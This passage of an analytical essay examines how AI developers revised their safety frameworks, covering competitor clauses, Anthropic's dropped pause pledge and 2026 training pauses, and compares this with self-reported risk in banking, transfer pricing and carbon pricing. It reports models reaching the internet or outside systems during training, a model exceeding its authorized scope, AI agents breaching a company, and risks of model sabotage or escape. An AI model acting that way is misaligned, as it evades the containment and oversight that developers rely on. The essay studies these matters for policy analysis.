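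Anthropic argued that its biological scenario involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It said this was more likely to happen through people bypassing the safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model. For automated AI research, it argued that the danger came mainly from a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

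This reasoning has some merit, but it is less convincing in the case of an employee who puts the weights online, since a single theft would give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic also offered no new evidence, so it could have made the same argument in 2024. Most importantly, it explained why it didn't need the wider protection but didn't say whether that protection was already in place. A company that couldn't meet the old standard would have had to delay Opus 4 or break its commitment. If Anthropic could meet the standard, saying so would have removed most of the suspicion.

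### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's revision of 15 April 2025 added a *competitor clause*, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had no such clause. Fortune (2025) contrasted the new clause, which could apply even to models presenting "critical risk", with the company's earlier refusal to release anything above "medium risk".

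To relax its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It has to remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. If every company followed these conditions, protection could fall almost to the level of the least careful developer, but not below it.

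OpenAI presented the revision as stricter in other respects. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. But the company also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The first framework's Critical level for persuasion had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their beliefs, which sounds severe enough to meet that definition. Fortune reported that experts were divided on the revision as a whole, and that some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

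### Why competitor clauses are hard to use well

Anthropic had a competitor clause before OpenAI did. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and required Anthropic to consult governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

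*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found such ideas in at least six of thirteen frameworks. The thirteen include Shanghai AI Lab's.

| Developer | How rivals can affect its safeguards (October 2025) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may lower them if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | It may adjust them under the conditions described above |
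| Google DeepMind | It may lower its security level if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta | A model meets a threshold only if the disaster would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | It measures the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including open models |
| Amazon | It measures help beyond public research or existing tools, which might include other models |

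Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025 to say that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September but kept a narrower version for security.

The argument for these clauses is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one unprotected model, a second company's expensive safeguards may not reduce the total danger much. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer has to establish three things to rely on this argument.

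Before a developer lowers its safeguards in response to a rival, it must know that the rival's model has reached the threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models, and a rival's published results may be incomplete or exaggerated. The developer must also know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but companies keep some safeguards secret, and using the model doesn't reveal all of them. Finally, it must show that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. A mistake on any of these points could lead a careful company to lower its safeguards without good reason, and competitive pressure gives companies a motive to make such mistakes.

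The third claim can fail even if the developer has perfect information about its rival. For example, 300 of 1,000 would-be attackers might know about an obscure model with no safeguards, while the other 700 use only a famous one. If the famous model's developer removes its safeguards too, the number of attackers with unguarded help rises from 300 to 1,000. The claim can also fail if the obscure model is hard to run, or if attackers can do more damage by combining two models with different strengths.

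The argument is weaker still for accidents. A model that harms vulnerable users does more harm if it has more users, whatever other companies do. If two models each have a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 percent, and the brief warns that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

The clauses could also lower standards across the industry without anyone deciding to lower them. If ten companies in turn each accept a change that raises total risk by 3 percent, which each might fairly call small, total risk rises by 34 percent. Williams and colleagues note that the same reasoning would look odd in aviation, where a company could hardly ask a regulator for looser rules because a competitor had killed more people. They describe no case in which an AI developer had used its clause by October 2025. Legal risk may be one deterrent,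 since a company that recognizes a danger, builds safeguards and then removes them would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

Anthropic had described its policy in May 2025 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks at acceptable levels. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, doesn't contain that commitment. It promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that have reached the threshold for automated research:

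- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own protection is as good as theirs.

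This leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The policy also reverses the effect of uncertainty about rivals. Under the old clause, Anthropic kept its safeguards unless it could establish that a rival lacked them. Now its promise to delay applies only if it has evidence about its rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation exists.

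Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. Politicians had also turned towards competitiveness and growth.

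The safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which said that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

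Anthropic's main argument for dropping the promise was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it dropped the promise because it expected the disadvantages of keeping it to become too great.

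In its analysis of the new policy, GovAI reports another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause. A softer rule might therefore produce more honest assessments. Removing the consequences does reduce that incentive, but it also removes the restraint that the threshold placed on Anthropic.

GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's revision at first and later became more positive, but they still worry that it makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report that admits high risk while justifying a release would attract less attention. They also write that Anthropic let people believe the pledge to pause was binding, when the competitor clause had always made it conditional.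 Some critics reply that the pledge was stronger than Anthropic's defenders now claim, and others have stopped trusting the company's promises.

GovAI adds that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. The company could also have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models.

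On balance, GovAI considers it better to admit the constraint than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic would break. The alternatives it considers are pausing and falling behind, or retaining the pledge and then using the competitor clause to get around it. Anthropic could also have promised to pause for a limited time, such as two months, which would have reduced the competitive damage and still given outsiders something to check.

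The new policy gave outsiders more information in return. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which also cover models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. It kept its existing safeguards. Later revisions both strengthened and weakened the policy. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic promised to share the full reports with at least 200 employees, instead of with all regular-clearance staff as it had promised before.

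The July revision also narrowed the threshold for automated research. If progress would have fallen to half its normal speed without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace of research. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold's stated aim is to detect runaway progress. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI researchers without triggering the strictest part of its policy.

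### Learning or erosion

In each of these cases, the developer announced the change on the day it took effect. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. The changes differ more in their timing, the support offered for them, and whether the developer had met the old standard.

| Change | Timing | Support offered | Did the developer meet the old standard? |
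|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Anthropic doubles the interval between tests | After a late round of tests | Experience of rushed testing | No, by three days |
| March 2025: Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 | An argument | Partly |
| April 2025: OpenAI adds a competitor clause | Four months before GPT-5, which it treated as High in biology | An argument | No known case had tested it |
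| May 2025: Anthropic excludes more insiders | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | An argument | Anthropic didn't say |
| February 2026: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Two weeks after it struggled to classify Opus 4.6 | Ambiguous test results and a prediction about rivals | By its own account, for the levels reached so far |

All five changes gave the developer more freedom, but that doesn't prove erosion, because the same companies tightened other rules. Anthropic's March 2025 revision, for instance, added a threshold for help to state weapons programs. Since 2026, Anthropic has mostly tightened rules on what it reports and who reviews it, while loosening rules on what it must do before it trains or releases a model.

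The October 2024 change looks most like learning, since Anthropic disclosed its own failures and explained their causes. Loosening a standard in May 2025, days before it applied and with only an argument to justify the change, looks most like erosion.

The February 2026 revision fits both explanations. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had difficulty classifying Opus 4.6 against a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Under the policy at the time, crossing that threshold would have required a full argument that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful aims. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. One could say that Anthropic removed a rule just as it was about to apply, or that it found the rule unworkable when it tried to apply it. Anthropic also had less to gain from the removal than the timing suggests, because it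 had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Calling this learning raises a further problem. Anthropic learned that its tests were ambiguous and that higher levels of protection would be very expensive, but it did not report learning that the dangers were smaller. When a developer relaxes a limit for reasons like these, outsiders find out how much the limit would have cost it, but they have no reason to think the risk has fallen.

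### Pauses, delays and withheld models

Developers also made sacrifices in 2026. Their reasons matter because a pause is not evidence that a published threshold works unless the threshold caused the pause.

| Restraint in 2026 | Immediate cause | Did a published threshold cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks stronger security (August) | It cannot rule out Critical cyber ability | Yes |
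| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run (August) | Astra's results and the Hugging Face breach | Partly |
| OpenAI limits access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities (September) | It designates Astra as Critical | Yes |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A model in training reaches the internet | No |
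| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model does poorly in internal safety tests | Apparently not |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments (summer) | Its models reach outside systems during tests | No |
| Anthropic delays training a new base model by over a month (disclosed in October) | It wants better protection against theft | It named none |

Astra is the best evidence that a threshold can restrain the developer that set it. OpenAI had published the Critical level long before any model came near it. The day after concluding that Astra might qualify, OpenAI announced this publicly. It then paused Astra work that didn't meet its stronger security requirements, although the assessment was still preliminary (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. After confirming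 the designation in September, OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

Even so, OpenAI made these decisions within weeks of the breach, when it was under unusual scrutiny. Nobody can tell whether it would have interpreted the same test results as cautiously under less scrutiny. It still began a limited rollout of Astra two days after the designation, and it offered ordinary customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

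The wider pause in August had mixed causes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said its new measures were not solely a response to the breach. The company stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, restarting it on 28 August. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that staff could not proceed with affected work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. An open-ended halt disrupts work more than a fixed one because managers can't plan around it.

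OpenAI's September halt directly followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The framework's thresholds describe what a model can do, so they don't determine how long a company should stop after its containment fails.

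OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows a similar gap. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI says only that it holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Its framework has no published limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions. Withholding a flagship model is expensive and probably reflects concern about safety, but outsiders can't use the decision to predict what OpenAI will do with a model that behaves slightly better.

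Anthropic's restraint is also hard to trace to a threshold. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened protection of its weights and other intellectual property. By then, Anthropic's policy committed it only to keep its ASL-3 security or something at least as strong. The policy recommended that the industry protect against hostile governments, but did not commit Anthropic to do so. If ASL-3 security was in place, the policy did not require the delay. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect its secrets. Separately, it paused some training environments and cyber tests because its models had reached real systems outside their testing environments.

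The delay did at least carry a cost. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. In the draft that Wang and Soni describe, it said a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. Thezvi's reading of the prospectus puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter. As a rough upper estimate, if a month's delay had pushed all of that growth back by a month, Anthropic would have earned about 12 percent, or roughly $650 million, less each month. The true loss must have been much smaller, because its existing models kept selling. The company also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford to wait.

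These pauses slightly weaken the case for dropping the pledge. They show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks without losing its position, but not that it could stop for the year or more that security against hostile governments might take. Anthropic still makes most slowing conditional on other developers. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company even if others don't, but that any wider pacing of development must involve the whole industry. In September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for that pacing, and the company released a new Opus model ten days later.

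A pause after a public failure is also weak evidence that a developer is careful. A careful company would stop to find out what went wrong, but a careless one might also stop, to calm its customers and lawyers. A pause prompted by a test result, before any harm occurs, is more informative because a careless company would have been more tempted to explain the result away. The clearest recorded example so far is the Astra work that was stopped in August.

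### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

Constantin reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026, saying that the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The announcement gave outsiders advance notice, which earlier revisions had not. But OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by late November, so outsiders do not know how the rules will change.

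OpenAI described new practices on 18 November. It now requires safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings. It also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to IT之家.

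OpenAI offered better evidence for some of these changes than either company gave for its revisions in 2025. It replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring switched on, and the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had broken in. Although a developer can prepare for a test on a known case, the result is still a measurement.

The practices all tighten OpenAI's procedures, but they leave open whether the company will keep the competitor clause, how it will define Critical, and whether it will set a limit for behavior like that of GPT-6.1 Astra. Readers can use Astra to check the new text. If OpenAI raises the Critical level so that Astra falls below it, the restrictions on that model could end even though its capabilities had not changed. To justify that, OpenAI would need to show what it had learned since September.

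## Self-set prices and self-reported risk in other markets

AI developers have published thresholds and safety budgets for only a few years, and these have had few real tests. Companies and banks have set their own prices and reported their own risks for much longer. In some cases, economists have enough records to compare their reports with what happened afterwards.

### Prices that hardly moved

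The term *administered price* comes from Gardiner Means, who worked at the US Department of Agriculture when he published a study of prices in the Depression (Time, *The No. 1 Phrase*). In that 1935 study, he defined it as "a price set by administrative action and held constant for a period of time" (quoted in Stigler and Kindahl, 1970, *The Emergence of "the" Problem of Industrial Prices*). One of his examples was General Motors, which might set a wholesale price for six months or a year and let buyers decide whether to buy at that price.

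Means counted how often some 677 wholesale prices changed from month to month between 1926 and 1933. Although demand collapsed in the Depression, fourteen of the prices never changed over that period and another seventy-seven changed only one to four times. He also noticed that industries with rigid prices often cut output steeply instead, while farmers kept producing almost as much as before even though farm prices fell sharply.

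A threshold that stays the same can mislead in a similar way. Five of the twelve developers with frameworks have never revised them. Their view of the risk may not have changed, or they may not have looked at the framework since writing it. If their models have improved in the meantime, something else has to change, such as the safeguards or how strictly the company interprets its framework.

Stigler and Kindahl described a serious weakness in Means's evidence. Means relied on government figures, and companies often gave the government list prices. Some manufacturers seem to have reported once a year. In one group of metal goods, 16.8 percent of reported price changes came in January, about twice the expected share.

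In 1943 the government's statisticians compared published steel prices with what customers had paid. In the second quarter of 1939, 79 percent of purchases of hot-rolled sheet were below the published price. In the next quarter the share rose to 96 percent, and buyers paid on average 15 percent less than the published price. By the end of 1941, when industry was busy, only 7 percent of purchases were below it. The prices customers paid had followed the market throughout. Stigler and Kindahl concluded that how often the published monthly prices changed mattered little, though they accepted that Means's larger claim was about the size of price changes and did not depend on their frequency.

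A lenient interpretation of a risk threshold is the AI developer's equivalent of a secret discount. Anthropic openly applied one for about a month in 2026, before it reworded its upper biological threshold. Outsiders would have trouble detecting one that a developer applied quietly. The statisticians could ask steel buyers for their invoices, but nobody outside a developer has a record of how its staff read a threshold.

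### Prices between units of one company

A company that makes parts in one country and sells the finished product in another has to set a *transfer price*, the amount one unit charges the other for the parts. Because the company is on both sides of the sale, it can choose a price that lowers its taxes.

Suppose a part costs $60 to make and the product sells for $100, so the company earns $40 in total. Its factory is in a country that taxes profits at 30 percent, and its sales unit is in one that taxes them at 10 percent.

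| | Transfer price $90 | Transfer price $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory's profit and tax | $30, tax $9 | $10, tax $3 |
| Sales unit's profit and tax | $10, tax $1 | $30, tax $3 |
| Total tax | $10 | $6 |

The company has saved $4 without changing what it makes or sells. It may keep a second price for internal decisions, because managers who based their orders on the tax price could order too many parts or too few.

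Most governments respond with the *arm's-length rule*, which requires the transfer price to match what two unrelated parties would agree on for the same or a similar product in similar circumstances. Eden (2012) traces the rule to the United States. It became the international standard after the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines in 1979.

Bernard, Jensen and Schott (2006), in *Transfer Pricing by U.S.-Based Multinational Firms*, compared what the same American exporter charged its own affiliates and its independent customers for the same product, shipped to the same country in the same month by the same mode of transport. Independent customers paid 43 percent more on average, according to the passage quoted in Organizations and Markets' *New Evidence on Multinational Transfer Pricing* (2006). The gap was only 8.8 percent for commodities, which differ little from seller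 to seller.

Part of the gap may be innocent, since a company doesn't have to advertise to its own affiliate or worry about whether it will pay. But Bernard and colleagues also found that the gap was wider for goods going to countries with lower corporate taxes, where a low transfer price shifts profit into the lower-tax country, and to countries with higher tariffs, where a low price reduces the duty. The cost of finding customers wouldn't explain either pattern.

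The commodity figure suggests that the arm's-length rule works when unrelated parties regularly trade the same good. If they trade the same copper every day, a tax inspector can look up the price. The US Congressional Budget Office likewise notes in Tax Notes' *CBO* that a clear comparable transaction limits a company's freedom to choose a price, but that some transactions have few comparables or none, especially for services and specialized goods. Tax authorities partly get around this by agreeing on a pricing method with a company before either side knows which price would favor it.

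Part of a safety budget, like copper, has a market price. Companies rent out AI chips, so an outsider can price the computing power a safety team receives. The choice of price matters if a developer states its budget in dollars. A developer whose chips cost it $1.50 an hour to run could value the safety team's time on them at a list price of $3, doubling its published spending without giving the team anything more. An arm's-length rule for safety budgets would settle which price to use, and the developer could commit to it before the year begins.

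Risk tolerance has no comparable market price, because the people exposed to a catastrophe never bargain with the developer over the risk. Insurance premiums don't provide one, because policies cap payouts and the worst losses would far exceed the cap.

### A carbon price that a company charges itself

Setting an internal carbon price resembles an AI developer's decision about how much to give up for safety. A company puts a price on damage that falls mostly on other people and charges itself that price. By 2020, more than 2,000 companies had told CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental reports, that they used an internal carbon price or planned to. The median price was $25 per ton of carbon dioxide.

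Most companies with an internal carbon price use a *shadow price*. When managers compare investments, they add the price of the emissions to the cost of each, but no money moves. Suppose a company can build a factory to an ordinary design or to a cleaner one that costs $3 million more and avoids 50,000 tons of emissions over its life. The cleaner design comes out cheaper only if the internal price is above $60 a ton. At $25, the avoided emissions are valued at $1.25 million, so the company builds the ordinary design. It can truthfully report that it applies a carbon price to every major investment, even if that price has never changed a decision.

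An *internal fee* is different because a department pays it out of its own budget. Microsoft has charged its business units such a fee since 2012. Yale University tested a fee of $40 a ton on some of its buildings in 2015 and 2016, and energy use in those buildings fell relative to buildings that weren't charged. This is decent evidence that real charges change behavior, although the trial was small and lasted a few months.

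Evidence from ordinary companies is harder to interpret. Companies that adopt an internal price may have planned to cut their emissions anyway, so comparing them with companies that have no such price can overstate the price's effect. Looking only at a company's total emissions can understate it. Microsoft reported that its emissions rose by about 29 percent between 2020 and 2023, largely because it was building data centers. Its fee was not high enough to stop that growth, but emissions might have risen more without it.

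A developer could run a safety budget as a fee of this kind. In the earlier example of expected harm, a model that doubled the success rate of an attack added $50 million a year in damage. The developer could charge the product team that amount. The team would then release the model only if it was worth more than the charge to the company, or would look for safeguards that cost less. Outsiders would want to know whether any money moved and whether the charge had ever changed a decision, since the carbon cases show that both are important.

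An internal carbon price is easier to check than a price an AI developer sets on harm. A company chooses its carbon price, but it calculates its emissions from fuel bills and standard conversion factors, which an auditor can check. An AI developer would choose the price of harm and also estimate how much harm to expect, so it could set a high price and then multiply it by a very small probability. Carbon prices can also be compared with outside benchmarks. A commission of economists estimated in 2017 that prices would need to reach $40 to $80 a ton by 2020 to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement, so a median internal price of $25 was low. A company covered by the European Union's emissions market can also compare its internal price with the market price it will have to pay.

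### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banking is the closest comparison with capability thresholds, because a bank's own estimate of its risk can determine how much *capital* the rules require it to have. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

The first international agreement on capital, Basel I, sorted loans into a few broad classes in 1988, with a fixed requirement for each. This gave banks a reason to pick the riskiest loans in a class, which earned more interest and needed no extra capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting large banks use their own risk models. For each borrower the bank estimates a *probability of default*, the chance that the borrower will fail to meet its debts within a year. A formula turns this into a risk weight, and the weight determines the capital:

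required capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

The median estimate in Germany was 0.38 percent, which gives a risk weight of about 65 percent and requires about €5.19 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending. If the right estimate were 0.54 percent, the bank would need €6.09. The bank produces this estimate itself, and a slightly lower one saves it money.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' own risk estimates with what happened, using German records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the model-based approach, but those banks made about half of the loans. Supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans, which took years. In the meantime, a bank's estimates determined the capital it needed for some of its loans but not for others, although it had to report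 estimates for both.

| Loans from the 45 banks | Estimate determines capital | Estimate has no effect on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate (range over five years) | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks predicted fewer defaults among the loans where a low prediction reduced the capital they had to hold, but those loans defaulted more often than the others. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which Behn and colleagues take as a sign that the banks knew about the extra risk and left it out of their reports. The researchers had to estimate the interest rates indirectly, for a small part of the sample, so this evidence is less certain than the default figures.

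The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of companies, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once. A company that defaults on one loan usually counts as in default on all its loans, so both banks were estimating the same default risk. The bank whose capital requirement depended on its estimate gave a figure 22 to 29 percent lower than the other bank's for the same company in the same year.

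The banks underestimated defaults most among the borrowers they rated safest, where the formula is steepest and lowering an estimate saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06 percent would default, and 0.53 percent did. This underestimate reduced the capital required for every €100 of unsecured lending from €6.10 to €1.90. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction. If the banks had used actual default rates throughout, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent.

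Banks' default estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when those loans moved to the new approach. But for loans made in the year after the reform, banks underestimated defaults in 2010 by about a percentage point more than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped giving their models bad news that was hard to prove, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. A bank can leave out such doubts without committing fraud or breaking any rule, and the model the supervisor approved still works as described.

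The approved models were also slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers were more likely to default. A model can rank risks correctly and still underestimate all of them. This is a problem for AI developers who point out that their tests rank models sensibly, because whether a model crosses a threshold depends on its absolute level of risk. An evaluation team could likewise run every planned test and leave out a tester's informal worry that the model was holding something back.

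Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found similar evidence in the United States. When several banks shared a loan, those with less capital reported a lower risk for it. The difference was greatest for large, risky and opaque loans, where an outsider would find it hardest to dispute a bank's estimate.

### Trading risk when capital runs short

Banks also report the risk of what they trade, and these reports are unusually easy to check. *Value at risk* is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reports accurately should breach that figure about 0.63 times per quarter. This holds however large its bets are, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure.

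Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The average of 0.54 breaches per quarter looks excellent, but the rate was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and fell to 0.15 afterwards. The banks' risk estimates were far too high in calm years and far too low during the crisis, when people most needed them.

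Some of this happened because markets fell further than anybody's model allowed for. Begley and colleagues therefore asked whether banks with less capital had more breaches than others in the same quarter. They found that a one-standard-deviation fall in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, about twice the overall average. The effect was stronger when the bank's share price had recently done badly, which makes it harder to raise money from shareholders, and when the financial system was under stress.

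A bank in trouble may also have a poor model. To address this objection, the study used the way the penalty for inaccurate estimates depends on the number of breaches. A bank with up to four breaches in a year is in a green zone, while one with five to nine is in a yellow zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and has to hold more capital. A bank with four breaches therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, whereas one with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it, and it is hard to see why the quality of their models would change so abruptly at the fifth breach.

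An AI developer's equivalent of scarce capital is probably a shrinking lead or a shortage of money. If the comparison holds, outsiders should trust a developer's threshold reports least when it has fallen behind a rival or needs a successful launch to raise funds. The cliff at the fifth breach also suggests that once a developer has been criticized for missing one of its own commitments, it loses less by missing the next.

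### Two repairs and their limits

The zones are part of *backtesting*, in which supervisors compare a bank's past estimates with its later losses. The bank must hold capital equal to a multiplier times its estimated ten-day loss. The multiplier is 3 in the green zone and rises to 4 for a bank with ten or more breaches in a year.

To see how well this works, suppose the true figure is 100, the year has 250 trading days, and daily gains and losses follow a bell curve.

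| | Honest report | 10% too low | 30% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figure | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Expected breaches in a year | 2.5 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Capital with a multiplier of 3 | 300 | 270 | 210 |
| Capital with a multiplier of 4 | 400 | 360 | 280 |

Backtesting would almost certainly catch the bank that understates its risk by 30 percent, but one that understates it by 10 percent would still stay in the green zone in about half of all years. The weak penalty is a bigger problem. Even with the highest multiplier, the bank that reports 70 needs capital of 280, less than the 300 it would have needed if it had reported honestly. Under this penalty alone, any bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter needs less capital than if it had told the truth, so only the supervisors' other powers deter it. Sizova models a regulator that chooses the capital requirement and the penalty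 together so that banks do best by reporting truthfully.

Delay weakens the penalty further. As Begley and colleagues point out, a bank saves capital today and is penalized later, if at all, when raising money may be easier. Similarly, a developer that understates a model's abilities gets to launch it immediately. Any penalty comes later, when the company is richer and the model may be obsolete.

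The second repair limits how much a bank can gain from its own model. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed on an *output floor*. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give.

A bank with €100 million of unsecured loans, all in the safest group from the German study, would need €8 million of capital under the standard approach of that period, which gave loans to unrated companies a risk weight of 100 percent. The bank's own model reduces this to €1.9 million. The floor raises it to €5.8 million, close to the €6.1 million that actual defaults would have justified.

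The floor does much less for a bank with a mixture of loans, because it applies to the total. If half of the lending is in the safest group and half in the riskiest, the model gives €7.7 million, which is above the floor but €2.5 million less than the €10.2 million that actual defaults would have justified. The floor can also be unfair, because a bank whose loans really are very safe has to hold almost as much capital as one that only claims this. That brings back some of the old temptation to choose riskier loans.

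An output floor for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards that every model above a certain size must have, however low the developer judges its risk to be. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections would only partly qualify, since they apply once the company itself decides that a model has reached the lower biological threshold. A real floor would waste some effort on harmless models, but a developer would gain less from a lenient assessment. Regulators could set the bank floor at 72.5 percent of an existing standard calculation, but AI has no standard risk calculation yet.

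### LIBOR: estimates of a trade that seldom happened

For decades, lenders tied mortgages, business loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars to LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. LIBOR came from a daily survey in which each bank on a panel estimated the interest rate it would have to pay to borrow from other banks. The organizers dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest.

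Dropping the extremes gives only partial protection against a liar. Suppose sixteen banks answer 3.01 percent, 3.02 percent and so on up to 3.16. The middle eight average 3.085 percent. If the bank that would have said 3.12 says 3.00 instead, the organizers throw its answer out, but a lower answer takes its place in the middle group and the average falls to 3.075 percent. On contracts worth $100 billion, that hundredth of a percentage point moves $2.5 million from one side to the other over three months.

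Banks had two motives for giving false answers. Their traders held contracts that would gain if LIBOR came out slightly higher or lower, and some asked the employees who submitted the bank's rate to adjust it. Then, during the financial crisis, a high answer would have publicly signaled that other banks no longer trusted the bank, so banks answered low to look healthy. Barclays admitted to both kinds of misreporting in June 2012 and paid British and American authorities about $450 million, and other banks later paid much more.

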